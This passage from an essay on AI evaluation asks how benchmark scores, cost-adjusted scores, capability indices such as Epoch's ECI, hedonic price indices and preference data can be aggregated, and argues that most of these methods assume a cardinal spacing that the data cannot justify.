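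There are infinitely many superlative indices. The usual ones nearly agree when prices and quantities change little, but Diewert warns that they may stop being exact after large changes. A flexible function can match the buyer's true preferences closely near one point and poorly elsewhere. This would matter for a quality-adjusted price index for AI services if, for example, a new model did the same work at a tenth of the price.

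### Which average fits which preferences

Developers usually combine a system's scores on several tasks by averaging them. If we treat the scores as quantities, we can work out which preferences make each kind of average an exact measure of how good a system is. Suppose Larch scores 80 on coding and 40 on translation, while Maple scores 60 and 58.

| Average | Larch | Maple | Maple compared with Larch |
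|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 59 | 1.7% worse |
| Geometric mean | 56.6 | 59.0 | 4.3% better |
| Minimum | 40 | 58 | 45% better |

The arithmetic mean is exact for a user who treats the tasks as perfect substitutes. Such a user would accept one point less on translation for one point more on coding, however bad the translations already were. Someone might have these preferences if they split their requests evenly between the two tasks and value every correct answer equally.

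The minimum is exact for perfect complements, where only the weaker score matters. For instance, a company might be unable to sell its software unless the code works and the menus are in good French. Raising Larch's coding score from 80 to 100 would not help that company.

The geometric mean is exact for a user with Cobb-Douglas preferences, like the firm in the earlier example. Such a user cares about percentage changes in scores, so doubling one score makes up for halving the other, and a point is worth more on the task where the system scores lower. For this user, Maple is 4.3% better than Larch in the sense that it is as good as a system that scores 4.3% higher than Larch on both tasks.

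All three belong to one family, which Diewert calls weighted means of order *r*. With scores *x*₁ and *x*₂ and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that add up to 1, the mean is:

(*w*₁*x*₁^*r* + *w*₂*x*₂^*r*)^(1/*r*)

Setting *r* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As *r* approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as *r* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Lower values of *r* penalise uneven scores more heavily. At *r* = −1, for example, Larch gets 53.3 and Maple 59.0.

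The ranking also depends on the weights. Larch has the higher arithmetic mean when the two tasks count equally, but Maple does when coding counts for less than about 47%. A developer that reports a plain average has therefore assumed both a value of *r* and a set of weights, and here a small change in either would reverse the ranking.

Scores also need a meaningful zero before we can say that one system is 4.3% better. Suppose that both tests use four-option multiple-choice questions, so that guessing scores 25. If we rescale the results so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 100, Larch gets 73.3 and 20 and Maple gets 46.7 and 44. The geometric means become 38.3 and 45.3, so Maple's lead grows from 4.3% to 18%. The arithmetic means keep their order under this rescaling.

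Points may not be equally valuable even on a single test. Going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because a user who never has to check the work saves much more time than one who still has to check all of it. The arithmetic mean counts both gains as five points. An alternative is to count the nines of reliability, so that 90% scores 1, 99% scores 2 and 99.9% scores 3. This suits someone who values every tenfold cut in the error rate equally, but it gives a perfect system an infinite score, which few users would accept as a measure of its value.

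### Scores that take account of cost

Many systems do better when the user spends more on a task, because they can work for longer or make several attempts. Suppose System A scores 70 for $5 or 75 for $20, while System B scores 60 for $1 or 80 for $30. B has the higher top score, but A does better with a budget of $5 or $20. B is the cheaper way to reach 60, and A is the cheaper way to reach 70.

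An expenditure-adjusted score turns these options into one number for each system. It is the score at zero cost that would be exactly as good, for a given user, as using the system at its best level of spending. If U(*s*, *x*) is the user's utility from a score of *s* at a cost of *x*, and the system reaches a score of *s*(*x*) when the user spends *x*, then the adjusted score *ŝ* satisfies:

U(*ŝ*, 0) = the highest value of U(*s*(*x*), *x*) over all levels of spending *x*

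In the simplest case, every point is worth the same amount of money to the user. We can then convert the cost into points, subtract it from the score, and keep the best result for each system. At $0.50 a point, $5 converts to 10 points, so A's score of 70 at that cost becomes 60. Its score of 75 at a cost of $20 becomes 35, so A's adjusted score is 60.

| Value of a point | A's adjusted score | B's adjusted score | A's net value | B's net value |
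|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 45 | 55 | $9 | $11 |
| $0.50 | 60 | 58 | $30 | $29 |
| $3 | 68.3 | 70 | $205 | $210 |

The winner changes twice. B leads when a point is worth less than $0.40, because its cheap option is good enough. A leads between $0.40 and $2.50. Above that, B leads again because the user is now willing to pay $30 for the best result. (At exactly $3 a point, A's two options are equally good, since the extra 5 points cost $15.)

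The last two columns give the same comparison in dollars, showing how much better off the user is with each system than with a score of zero at no cost. Differences in this money measure of utility show how much better one system is than another for the user. At $0.50 a point, choosing B instead of A would leave the user the equivalent of $1 worse off on each task.

Even if all buyers agree on which answers are better, they differ in how much they would pay for the improvement, so a single ranking can't serve everyone. A developer could instead publish the whole range of results and let buyers enter what a point is worth to them.

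### The saving relative to human labour

Instead of asking users what a point is worth, we can compare the system with a person who does the same work. The saving is what a person would charge to reach the system's score, minus what the system costs, at the level of spending where this difference is largest:

saving = the highest value of (cost of a person reaching *s*(*x*)) − *x*

If a person charges $2 per point, a score of 70 costs $140. A reaches 70 for $5, saving $135, which is more than it would save at 75. B saves the most at 80, which it reaches for $30 instead of $160, saving $130. These savings equal the net values we would get by valuing each point at $2.

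People's costs seldom rise linearly with the score, however. Suppose the first 70 points still cost $2 each but every further point costs $5, because the hardest parts take an expert much longer. A person would charge $165 for a score of 75 and $190 for a score of 80. A now saves at most $145 and B saves $160, so the ranking reverses even though neither system has changed.

The ratio of a system's cost to the human cost can give yet another answer. With human labour at $2 a point, B reaches 60 at 1/120 of the human cost, while A reaches 70 at 1/28 of it. But B's cheap option saves only $119, compared with $135 for A. The ratio is more useful for tracking how quickly a fixed piece of work gets cheaper, and the saving for choosing a system. The saving is also undefined at any score that people can't reach at any price.

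### Prices that benchmarks do not have

Diewert's exact formulas assume that buyers know the prices and spend optimally. He calls this a major objection to the economic approach, since households may not even have consistent preferences. He replies that people buy more of a product when its price falls significantly, and that the theory merely formalises this.

An exact index needs more than this reply establishes. Someone who split a fixed budget between two services at random would also, on average, buy less of a service when its price rose, because the same money would buy less of it. That person would have no utility function for the index to measure. The theory also usually assumes that tastes stay the same between the periods being compared.

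A more basic difficulty is that nobody buys benchmark scores separately. The firm in the earlier example could buy one more translation task for $1, so its purchases showed how it valued translation relative to coding. A user can't pay Larch's developer $1 for another point on translation, and has to accept both of Larch's scores or choose a different system.

We learn only a little about a user's preferences from their choice between whole systems. If a user with linear preferences picks Maple over Larch at the same price, we know that 18 extra points on translation are worth at least as much to them as 20 extra points on coding. Their weight on coding could still be anything from 0% to about 47%. Arena's voters pay nothing for either answer, so their votes don't show how much money an improvement is worth to them.

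The weights therefore have to come from another source, and the most direct is willingness to pay, because it measures what an improvement is worth to the person who would use it. We could ask programmers how much more they would pay each month for a system that fixed 80% of their bugs instead of 70%. But people may answer hypothetical questions carelessly, and few know how ten more points on a benchmark would affect their work.

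Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. A student might pay $0.20 for an improvement that a bank would buy for $3, even if it helped the student more. Adding up these amounts would give the bank's preferences fifteen times the weight of the student's. People may also pay for something that does them no good. The participants in the sycophancy experiments rated flattering replies more highly, so they might well have paid extra for them.

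The cost of human labour is easier to observe, because firms know what they pay their staff. But it may be far more than the work is worth. Suppose a system charges $5 for a report that a consultant would write for $140, and the user values the report at only $30. The system appears to save $135, but the user gains only $25, because they would not have bought the report from the consultant.

Labour costs also need to include checking and repairs. If a person spends $10 of their time reviewing each report and has to redo half of them at $140 each, the average cost of using the system is $5 + $10 + $70 = $85, and the saving falls from $135 to $55. Even a careful estimate depends on local wages, so the same system would be worth half as much in a country where consultants charge half as much. This dependence on wages is reasonable in an estimate of money saved but odd in a measure of how good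 the reports are.

Market prices come from real transactions, and in one case they measure exactly how much better one product is than another for a buyer. Diewert shows that if a buyer regards several products as perfect substitutes and still buys some of each, their prices must be proportional to their quality. If one model costs twice as much per request as another, and such a user buys requests to both, a request to the more expensive model must be worth twice as much to that user. Otherwise they would buy only the model that gave more value per dollar.

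In practice, many users buy only one AI service. The service is worth at least $20 a month to a subscriber who pays that much, but it could be worth $25 or $500. Competition can also push a price far below what buyers would pay, and a developer may charge less than its costs to attract customers. Under a flat subscription, another coding request and another translation request both cost the user nothing extra, so the price is no evidence of how much they value one relative to the other.

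## Ordinal indices, which only get the order right

Without prices or some other source of weights, we often can't tell how much better one output is than another, but we may still know which is better. An ordinal index gives only that order, and for some decisions the order is enough. Suppose a developer has a model write eight replies to a prompt and sends the user the one with the highest score. If none of the scores are negative, squaring them all wouldn't change which reply the user gets.

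An ordinal index is also enough to count how many of a system's outputs beat a fixed reference answer. But comparing averages requires more than the correct order, and most published scores are averages.

### Averages can reverse

Suppose a user values System P's outputs on two tasks at 90 and 20, and System Q's at 50 and 50. A second score is ten times the square root of each value.

| | User's value | Square-root score |
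|---|---|---|
| P on task 1 | 90 | 94.9 |
| P on task 2 | 20 | 44.7 |
| Q on task 1 | 50 | 70.7 |
| Q on task 2 | 50 | 70.7 |
| Mean for P | 55 | 69.8 |
| Mean for Q | 50 | 70.7 |

The square-root score ranks all the outputs correctly, but its mean is higher for Q, while the mean of the user's values is higher for P. The square-root score therefore gives the wrong system the higher mean if the user's values are on an interval scale. But if we know only the order of the outputs, we have no reason to trust one mean over the other.

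The result depends on whether P's advantage on task 1 is bigger than its disadvantage on task 2, which an ordering alone can't determine. In the user's values, the advantage is 40 and the disadvantage is 30, but on the square-root score they are 24.2 and 26.0.

The order alone is sometimes enough to compare two systems' mean scores. We can line up each system's outputs from best to worst and compare the two lists place by place. If P's output is at least as good as Q's in every place, P's mean is at least as high on every score that preserves the order. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. If each system is ahead in some places, as here, some order-preserving scores give P the higher mean and others give it to Q. The test also requires an ordering that covers outputs on different tasks, which comparisons between replies to the same prompt don't provide.

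Rates of progress can reverse in the same way. If three successive versions of a model score 20, 50 and 90, progress speeds up, with a gain of 30 points followed by one of 40. On the square-root score, the versions get 44.7, 70.7 and 94.9, so progress slows, with a gain of 26.0 points followed by one of 24.2. Comparisons of value for money can also reverse. If the oldest version costs $1 per task and the newest costs $3, the newest gives more points per dollar on the original score (30 against 20), but the oldest gives more on the square-root score (44.7 against 31.6).

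### Utilities that can be averaged

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between gambles can reveal how far apart outcomes are in value, which a ranking leaves out. In the example, we could ask the user to choose between a certain output worth 50 and a coin toss between the outputs worth 90 and 20. A user who will need only one of the two tasks, decided by a coin toss, faces this same choice between Q and P.

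Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that preferences between gambles are complete and transitive, and add two further conditions:

- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a 30% chance of A is better than a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same result in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

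We can then construct a utility function by assigning 1 to the best output and 0 to the worst. Any other output gets the probability *p* at which the user is indifferent between that output and a gamble that gives the best output with probability *p* and the worst otherwise.

By independence, we can replace each output in a gamble with its equivalent gamble between the best and worst outputs without making the whole any better or worse. This leaves a single gamble between best and worst, whose chance of yielding the best output is the average of the original outputs' utilities. The user always prefers a higher chance of the best output, so they rank gambles by average utility.

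P's two outputs have utilities of 1 and 0, which average 0.5. If the user finds Q's output exactly as good as a 52% chance of P's better output, as the square-root score would imply, Q's average is 0.52 and Q wins. If the figure is 43%, as the user's original values would imply, P wins.

The values 0 and 1 for the worst and best outputs are arbitrary, but once they are chosen, every other utility is fixed. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change how the averages rank, whereas taking square roots would change some of the predicted choices. Utility is therefore on an interval scale.

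A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility partly reflects the user's attitude to risk. Someone who chooses a certain output over a coin toss between a better and a worse one may do so because they dislike gambling. The utility can therefore space outputs differently from an exact index, which measures improvements in money or quantities of goods.

People also violate the axioms. In the usual dollar version of an example Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. A developer violates continuity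 if it would never accept even a tiny chance of a dangerous output in return for better ordinary replies.

Raters whose choices are used to train reward models, and visitors who vote on Arena, compare outputs with one another rather than with gambles between outputs. So their choices provide no evidence that the average of the resulting scores matches anyone's average utility.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

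Claims about how fast AI is improving need a scale on which the gaps between scores are meaningful. Individual benchmarks don't last long enough to provide one. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, notes in *Interpreting ECI* that they tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score close to the maximum. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

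The index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. It then assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models near that level. Epoch compares WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

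| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch fits all the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes together from benchmark scores alone, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

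The logistic curve determines the spacing of ECI scores. A model's odds of success are its expected score divided by the amount it falls short of 100%, and each ECI point multiplies those odds by a factor that depends on the benchmark but not on the model's starting score. Ten points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML. The benchmark scores alone do not determine this spacing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes its approach as the simplest statistical framework possible and assumes that accuracy rises roughly linearly with capability over part of the range.

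Another scale would fit the scores equally well. Suppose we give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a capability *K* of 1 and double *K* for every ten ECI points, so that GPT-5 gets 4 and a model with an ECI of 160 gets 8. If we convert each benchmark's difficulty to the new scale in the same way and call it *B*, the formula becomes:

expected score = *K*^*a* / (*K*^*a* + *B*^*a*)

Here *a* is a constant for each benchmark, equal to its old slope times 10/ln 2. Every predicted score is the same as before, so no set of benchmark results could favour one scale over the other. But a steady gain of ten ECI points a year is exponential growth on the new scale.

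Epoch AI says that the index is linear and that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things we care about need not be linear in ECI. One example is the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be a sixteenfold increase.

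### Whether capability has a scale at all

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure shows how much more capable one model is than another. Such a measure would need equal differences in score to match equal differences in the skill it tests, such as answering maths questions, and that skill would have to be proportional to what we care about, such as being good at maths. If both relationships hold only loosely, we can still conclude that the higher scorer is probably better, but they must be almost exact for us to conclude how much better.

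Lewis argues that the spacing of ECI scores is set by the choice of a logistic curve, much as IQ scores follow a bell curve by convention. Using another S-shaped curve would probably change the broad trend little. The more serious assumption is that all benchmarks, whether they test chess puzzles or science questions, have the same curve apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the scores determine only how models rank in capability, not how far apart they are.

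The mix of benchmarks also changes over time. The ECI shows progress speeding up in 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. Many of the benchmarks introduced since then test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis finds that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older benchmarks. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from testing reasoning models on what they do best, though Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

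Time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, but Lewis thinks they exaggerate progress. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step between these two versions would be bigger than all the progress in AI before it. Taking logarithms avoids this conclusion, but then we need a reason to think capability is proportional to the logarithm.

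In the comments on a cross-post of *General capability*, one reader objected, citing a correlation of 0.85 between the ECI and METR's time horizons as evidence that different tests measure the same thing. Lewis agreed that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but replied that this supports predictions about which model will do better, not how much better. Another commenter argued that time horizons should go on a logarithmic scale, where the trend is close to a straight line. Lewis answered that a scale's convenience for graphing doesn't show whether capability grows with the time horizon or with its logarithm.

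Lewis is right that a correlation between two measures can't establish how either is spaced. But a weaker version of Epoch's claim holds. If the curves fit well, equal ECI steps multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. This helps predict benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that the steps are worth the same to a user. Raising the odds from 1 to 8 increases a model's success rate from 50% to 89%, while raising them from 100 to 800 increases it from 99.0% to 99.9%. A user who checks every answer anyway may care only about the first improvement, while a hospital may have no use for the system until it reaches 99.9%.

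*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay, similarly criticizes people who plot benchmark scores over time and look for speed-ups and turning points. It suggests instead tracking specific milestones, comparing sample outputs from different models, or looking at usage and willingness to pay. Lewis also considers economic measures the least bad option, because they largely avoid the question of what capability means.

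### Two scales for the same errors

Whether weaker models are catching up can also depend on the choice of scale. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that models trained on a small, fixed budget will eventually perform almost as well as those whose developers spend exponentially more. They reason that better hardware and algorithms help everyone, and that extra computing power brings diminishing returns.

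*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the earlier paper, shows that this conclusion depends on how we measure performance. If a measure rises smoothly with computing power and has an upper limit, the two models' scores must eventually converge, because both approach that limit. If a measure has no limit and grows with some regularity, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. That is extremely slow, so most unbounded measures leave a lasting gap.

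An error rate can't fall below zero, so differences in error rates shrink. But we can count the nines of reliability, as in the previous section, by taking the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate. Fogelson and colleagues show that this measure rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Suppose two models start with a 10% error rate, which halves each year for the cheap model and falls tenfold each year for the expensive one.

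| Year | Error rate, cheap model | Error rate, expensive model | Gap in error rate | Gap in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 4 points | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.01% | 1.24 points | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.16% | 0.00001% | 0.16 points | 4.2 |

After the first year, the models converge on one measure and diverge on the other, though both measures always rank them the same way.

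Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible between checks. That engineer will eventually notice little difference between the cheap and expensive models, because success can't exceed 100%. The other wants to give the agent the longest task it can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. If a task consists of independent steps and one error ruins it, the number of steps an agent can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. If the table shows errors per step, in year 3 the cheap model could manage about 55 steps and the expensive one about 6,900.

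Ratings from contests have the same ambiguity. Against a fixed opponent with a Bradley-Terry strength of 1, a system with a strength of 99 wins 99% of the time and one with a strength of 999 wins 99.9% of the time. The second system's strength is about ten times the first's, though their win rates are almost equal. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. For anyone who just wants to beat humans at chess, further improvement is worthless, however much it raises the program's strength.

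These results describe the distant future. The gap on a bounded measure can widen for years before it narrows, as it does in year 1 of the table. The error formulas also simplify how models fail by treating the parts of an answer as independent. In a winner-take-all contest, the expensive model could keep winning however small its lead became.

### A price index that needs the spacing

An estimate of how fast AI is getting cheaper can change by more than half even when the ranking of models barely changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI text and code services has fallen. A matched-model index, which tracks each model's own price from month to month, misses most of this fall because developers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

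A hedonic index tries to compare prices at constant quality. Suppose a weak model costs $1 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and a strong one costs $4. A new model then enters at $1. If its capability is halfway between the other two, the old prices imply that it should cost $2, which is halfway between $1 and $4 in percentage terms, so the price at that level of quality has fallen by half. But if another scale ranks the three models in the same order and puts the new one only a quarter of the way up, the implied price is about $1.41 and the fall is only 29%.

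Zhu does this for the whole market with a regression:

log price = constant + β × capability + effect of the month

β measures how steeply prices rise with capability, and changes in the month effects measure how prices change at constant capability. The data include 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, and 4,605 benchmark scores from which Zhu estimates the capability of 782 models. The main comparison covers January 2025 to July 2026 and uses the 496 models with prices and a capability estimate on both versions of the scale described below. Zhu re-estimates β in rolling 13-month windows, so the value of capability can change over time.

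Capability comes from a statistical model similar to Epoch's, with ten benchmarks linking older AI models to newer ones. Zhu tested whether these benchmarks work the same way for AI models released in different years. The test could cover nine of them, and six failed: MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and the ARC set of science questions (which is unrelated to ARC-AGI). We would expect this if newer models had seen the questions in training, though models from different years also differ in other ways.

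Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six flagged benchmarks. The model rankings hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales. But the estimated annual fall in the quality-adjusted price shrank from 0.89 to 0.38 in logarithms, or from about 59% to 32%. That estimate treats each model's capability as known exactly, so Zhu also tried two ways of allowing for uncertainty about it.

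| Treatment of uncertainty | Annual fall in log price, all ten benchmarks | Annual fall without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimates, treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. Regression calibration pulls each uncertain estimate towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month. The plausible-values method, which Zhu chose in advance, draws 20 possible capability values for each model, calculates the index for each draw and combines the results. The draws don't take prices into account, which weakens the estimated link between price and capability and makes the fall look slower. Under this method, removing the six benchmarks lowers the estimate by 0.17, but the interval for that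 drop runs from −0.32 to 0.67, so it could be zero. Under the other two methods, the drop is clearly above zero.

The drop comes from β, whose median estimate over the windows fell from 1.00 to 0.48 when Zhu removed the six benchmarks. With point estimates, the average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations on either scale, but with the lower β that improvement counted for about half as much. Posted prices rose slightly over the period, by 0.07 a year in logarithms, so the entire quality-adjusted fall depends on the value the index assigns to the gain in capability.

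All six estimates are well above the matched-model index's 0.07 a year, so Zhu has a good case that following existing models understates the fall. The size of the fall is much less certain. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the total change on the plausible-values estimate, and that index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu also had no record of private discounts or, for most of the data, of how much buyers spent on each model. When Zhu used the price of a completed task instead of the price per token, Zhu couldn't tell from the data whether prices had risen or fallen.

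Even with complete data, the index would describe how list prices vary with benchmark capability, which need not match what buyers value. Zhu's only check against human preferences compares the capability scale with the Arena leaderboard's ranking of 69 models by visitors' votes. More capable models tend to rank higher, with a correlation of −0.700 (negative because the best model has rank 1). Zhu considers this weak support, since almost any competent measure of capability would pass this test. A comparison with ranks also can't show which version of the scale has the right spacing.

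## Combining tasks and people into one score

A benchmark combines results on many tasks, and a vote-based rating combines the choices of many people. Somebody has to decide how much each task and each person counts, so the total could rank systems in the wrong order even if the score for every task and every person were right.

### When values can be added

Adding up a system's results across tasks makes sense only if the user's preferences are separable, meaning that preferences over some tasks do not depend on how well the system does on the others. Suppose two systems translate equally well, but one is better at coding and the other at maths. If a user with separable preferences prefers the better coding system when both translate badly, they will also prefer it when both translate well.

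Debreu showed in 1960 what separability buys. If at least three tasks matter to the user, and the user's preferences are continuous and separable for every group of tasks, they have a utility function of this form:

*u* = *v*₁(*x*₁) + *v*₂(*x*₂) + … + *v*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ is the system's result on task 1, and *v*₁ converts that result into value. With only two tasks, the theorem needs a further condition. We can add a constant to any of the *v*s, or multiply all of them by the same positive number, but we can't rescale only one. The additive form therefore fixes how much an improvement on one task is worth compared with an improvement on another.

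A plain average is the special case in which every *v* is a straight line with the same slope. The geometric mean also fits the formula when all scores are positive, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. So a user can care a lot about balance between tasks and still have separable preferences.

A programmer who values good documentation only if the code runs does not have separable preferences. If we give 100 points for code that runs, 100 for good documentation, and average the two, well-documented code that doesn't run scores 50, even though this programmer places no value on its documentation.

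| Code | Documentation | Plain average | Programmer's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Good | 100 | 1st |
| Runs | Poor | 50 | 2nd |
| Fails | Good | 50 | Joint 3rd |
| Fails | Poor | 0 | Joint 3rd |

An additive utility function gives good documentation the same extra value whether or not the code runs. But the programmer values good documentation only when the code runs, so no choice of weights can match their preferences. The remedy is to score code and documentation together as a single task, then add that score to the scores for unrelated tasks such as translation.

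### When a pass rate is enough

Many benchmarks report only the share of tasks a system passes. In a note on measures of model ability, METR (2026) tentatively suggests that this share could be enough if either every task is equally valuable or the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every system.

If every task is equally valuable, regardless of which others the system passes, the total value is the number of passes times the value of one pass. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that averaging a benchmark's questions with equal weights implicitly relies on this assumption. That is hard to believe for a benchmark that mixes, say, trivia with medical advice.

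The pass rate can rank systems correctly even when tasks differ in value, provided all systems find the tasks hard in the same order. With five tasks, a system that passes three must have passed the three easiest, and one that passes four must have passed those three and the next easiest. The second system is then at least as good for any user who never minds an extra pass, including the programmer. The pass rate doesn't measure how much better it is, because the fourth task might be worth almost nothing or more than the other three together.

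This argument works when each system reliably passes or fails each task. If systems pass only some of the time, the ranking can depend on how the tasks are weighted, even when the same tasks are harder for every system. Suppose System P passes an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, while System Q passes them 60% and 45% of the time. P has the higher average pass rate (55% against 52.5%), but Q scores higher if the hard task counts three times as much as the easy one.

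The order of difficulty may also differ between systems. In Epoch AI's fitted curves, ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model with an ECI of 140, but easier for a model with an ECI of 150.

### Comparisons that leave out importance

When tasks differ in value and no system is better at all of them, we need to know how much each improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that the usual data for training language models can't show this, because it records only which of two replies to the same prompt a rater preferred.

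In one example, Model B beats Model A on two of three prompts, but only by small improvements worth 0.2 each. On the third, Model A avoids a serious medical error, and avoiding it is worth 100. Model A is far better overall, although it loses on most prompts.

They prove that no method using only such comparisons can always find the most preferred model. Suppose models A and B differ on two prompts, with A better on one and B better on the other. Two developers agree on which reply is better for each prompt, but one thinks A's advantage matters more and the other thinks B's does. Both would give the same comparisons, so any method would choose the same model for both, and one developer would get the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help.

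The proof covers only comparisons between replies to the same prompt, not all ordinal data. If we asked each developer which of the two models they preferred, their answers would also be ordinal, and they would settle the matter. But Whitfill and Slocum note that a rater might need weeks to decide between two whole models, and a training method has to choose among far more than two.

These trade-offs arise in practice. Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses comparisons to adjust the language model without a separate reward model. They tracked 100 test prompts during training. The model improved on average, but on 27% of the prompts it fitted the raters' preferences less well than at the start.

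A Bradley-Terry model doesn't measure how strongly people feel, because its strengths reflect only how votes split. It would treat correcting an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice as equally large improvements, since almost everyone would prefer the corrected reply in each case. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair of replies, which is too few to estimate even the split.

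### Asking raters what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose to solve this by asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. They collected these answers from five raters for more than 25,000 pairs of replies. The raters said that this took only about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. The training method then assigns values to replies so that the difference within each pair matches the stated amount as closely as possible.

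In the most direct test, raters compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred as a whole. Training on the amounts favoured the rater's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured a model the rater liked at least as much as the other 92% of the time, compared with 33% for ordinary DPO.

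The results from full training runs are more modest. The method that used the amounts produced the preferred reply about as often as DPO (51.6% against 51.1%). It did better when the researchers weighted each case by what raters would pay (56.7% against 52.8%), and worse on questions of style (55.6% against 66.7%). We would expect this from a method that gives more weight to the improvements raters consider important. But weighting cases by willingness to pay assumes that willingness to pay measures importance, which is in doubt.

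Whitfill and Slocum prove that their method finds the most preferred model if it has enough data and the following assumptions hold:

- The value of a reply doesn't depend on the replies to other prompts. This excludes the programmer, if the code and the documentation come from separate prompts.
- Each extra dollar is worth the same to a rater, so that an improvement worth $5 is exactly as good as five improvements worth $1.
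- Raters can state these amounts accurately, even though nobody makes them pay.

Whitfill and Slocum also divide each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of that rater's answers, so that a rater who names large sums doesn't dominate. Dividing by a constant doesn't change one person's preferences, but it changes how much each person counts when we pool several people's answers. A rater who cares ten times as much about every improvement has the same influence as one who hardly cares. They avoid this problem by assuming that all the raters are reporting a single developer's preferences, but that assumption doesn't work for a score meant to reflect the preferences of users.

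### Tasks as voters

We could avoid measuring intensity by letting each task rank the systems and treating the rankings as votes. A theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 limits what this can achieve. With at least two tasks and three systems, no rule for combining the rankings satisfies all of these conditions:

- Whatever the tasks' rankings, the rule produces a complete and transitive overall ranking.
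- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task ranks A against B, and not on where any other system comes.
- No single task always decides the overall ranking.

The theorem doesn't apply to an average of scores, because an average uses the size of the gaps between systems as well as their order. But to use those gaps, we have to know how a point on one task compares with a point on another.

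*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to metrics instead of tasks. It uses results from HELM, a suite that recorded several metrics for each language model on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Three models had the following results on formal logic.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
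| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Shorter times and lengths are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so a majority vote across the metrics produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

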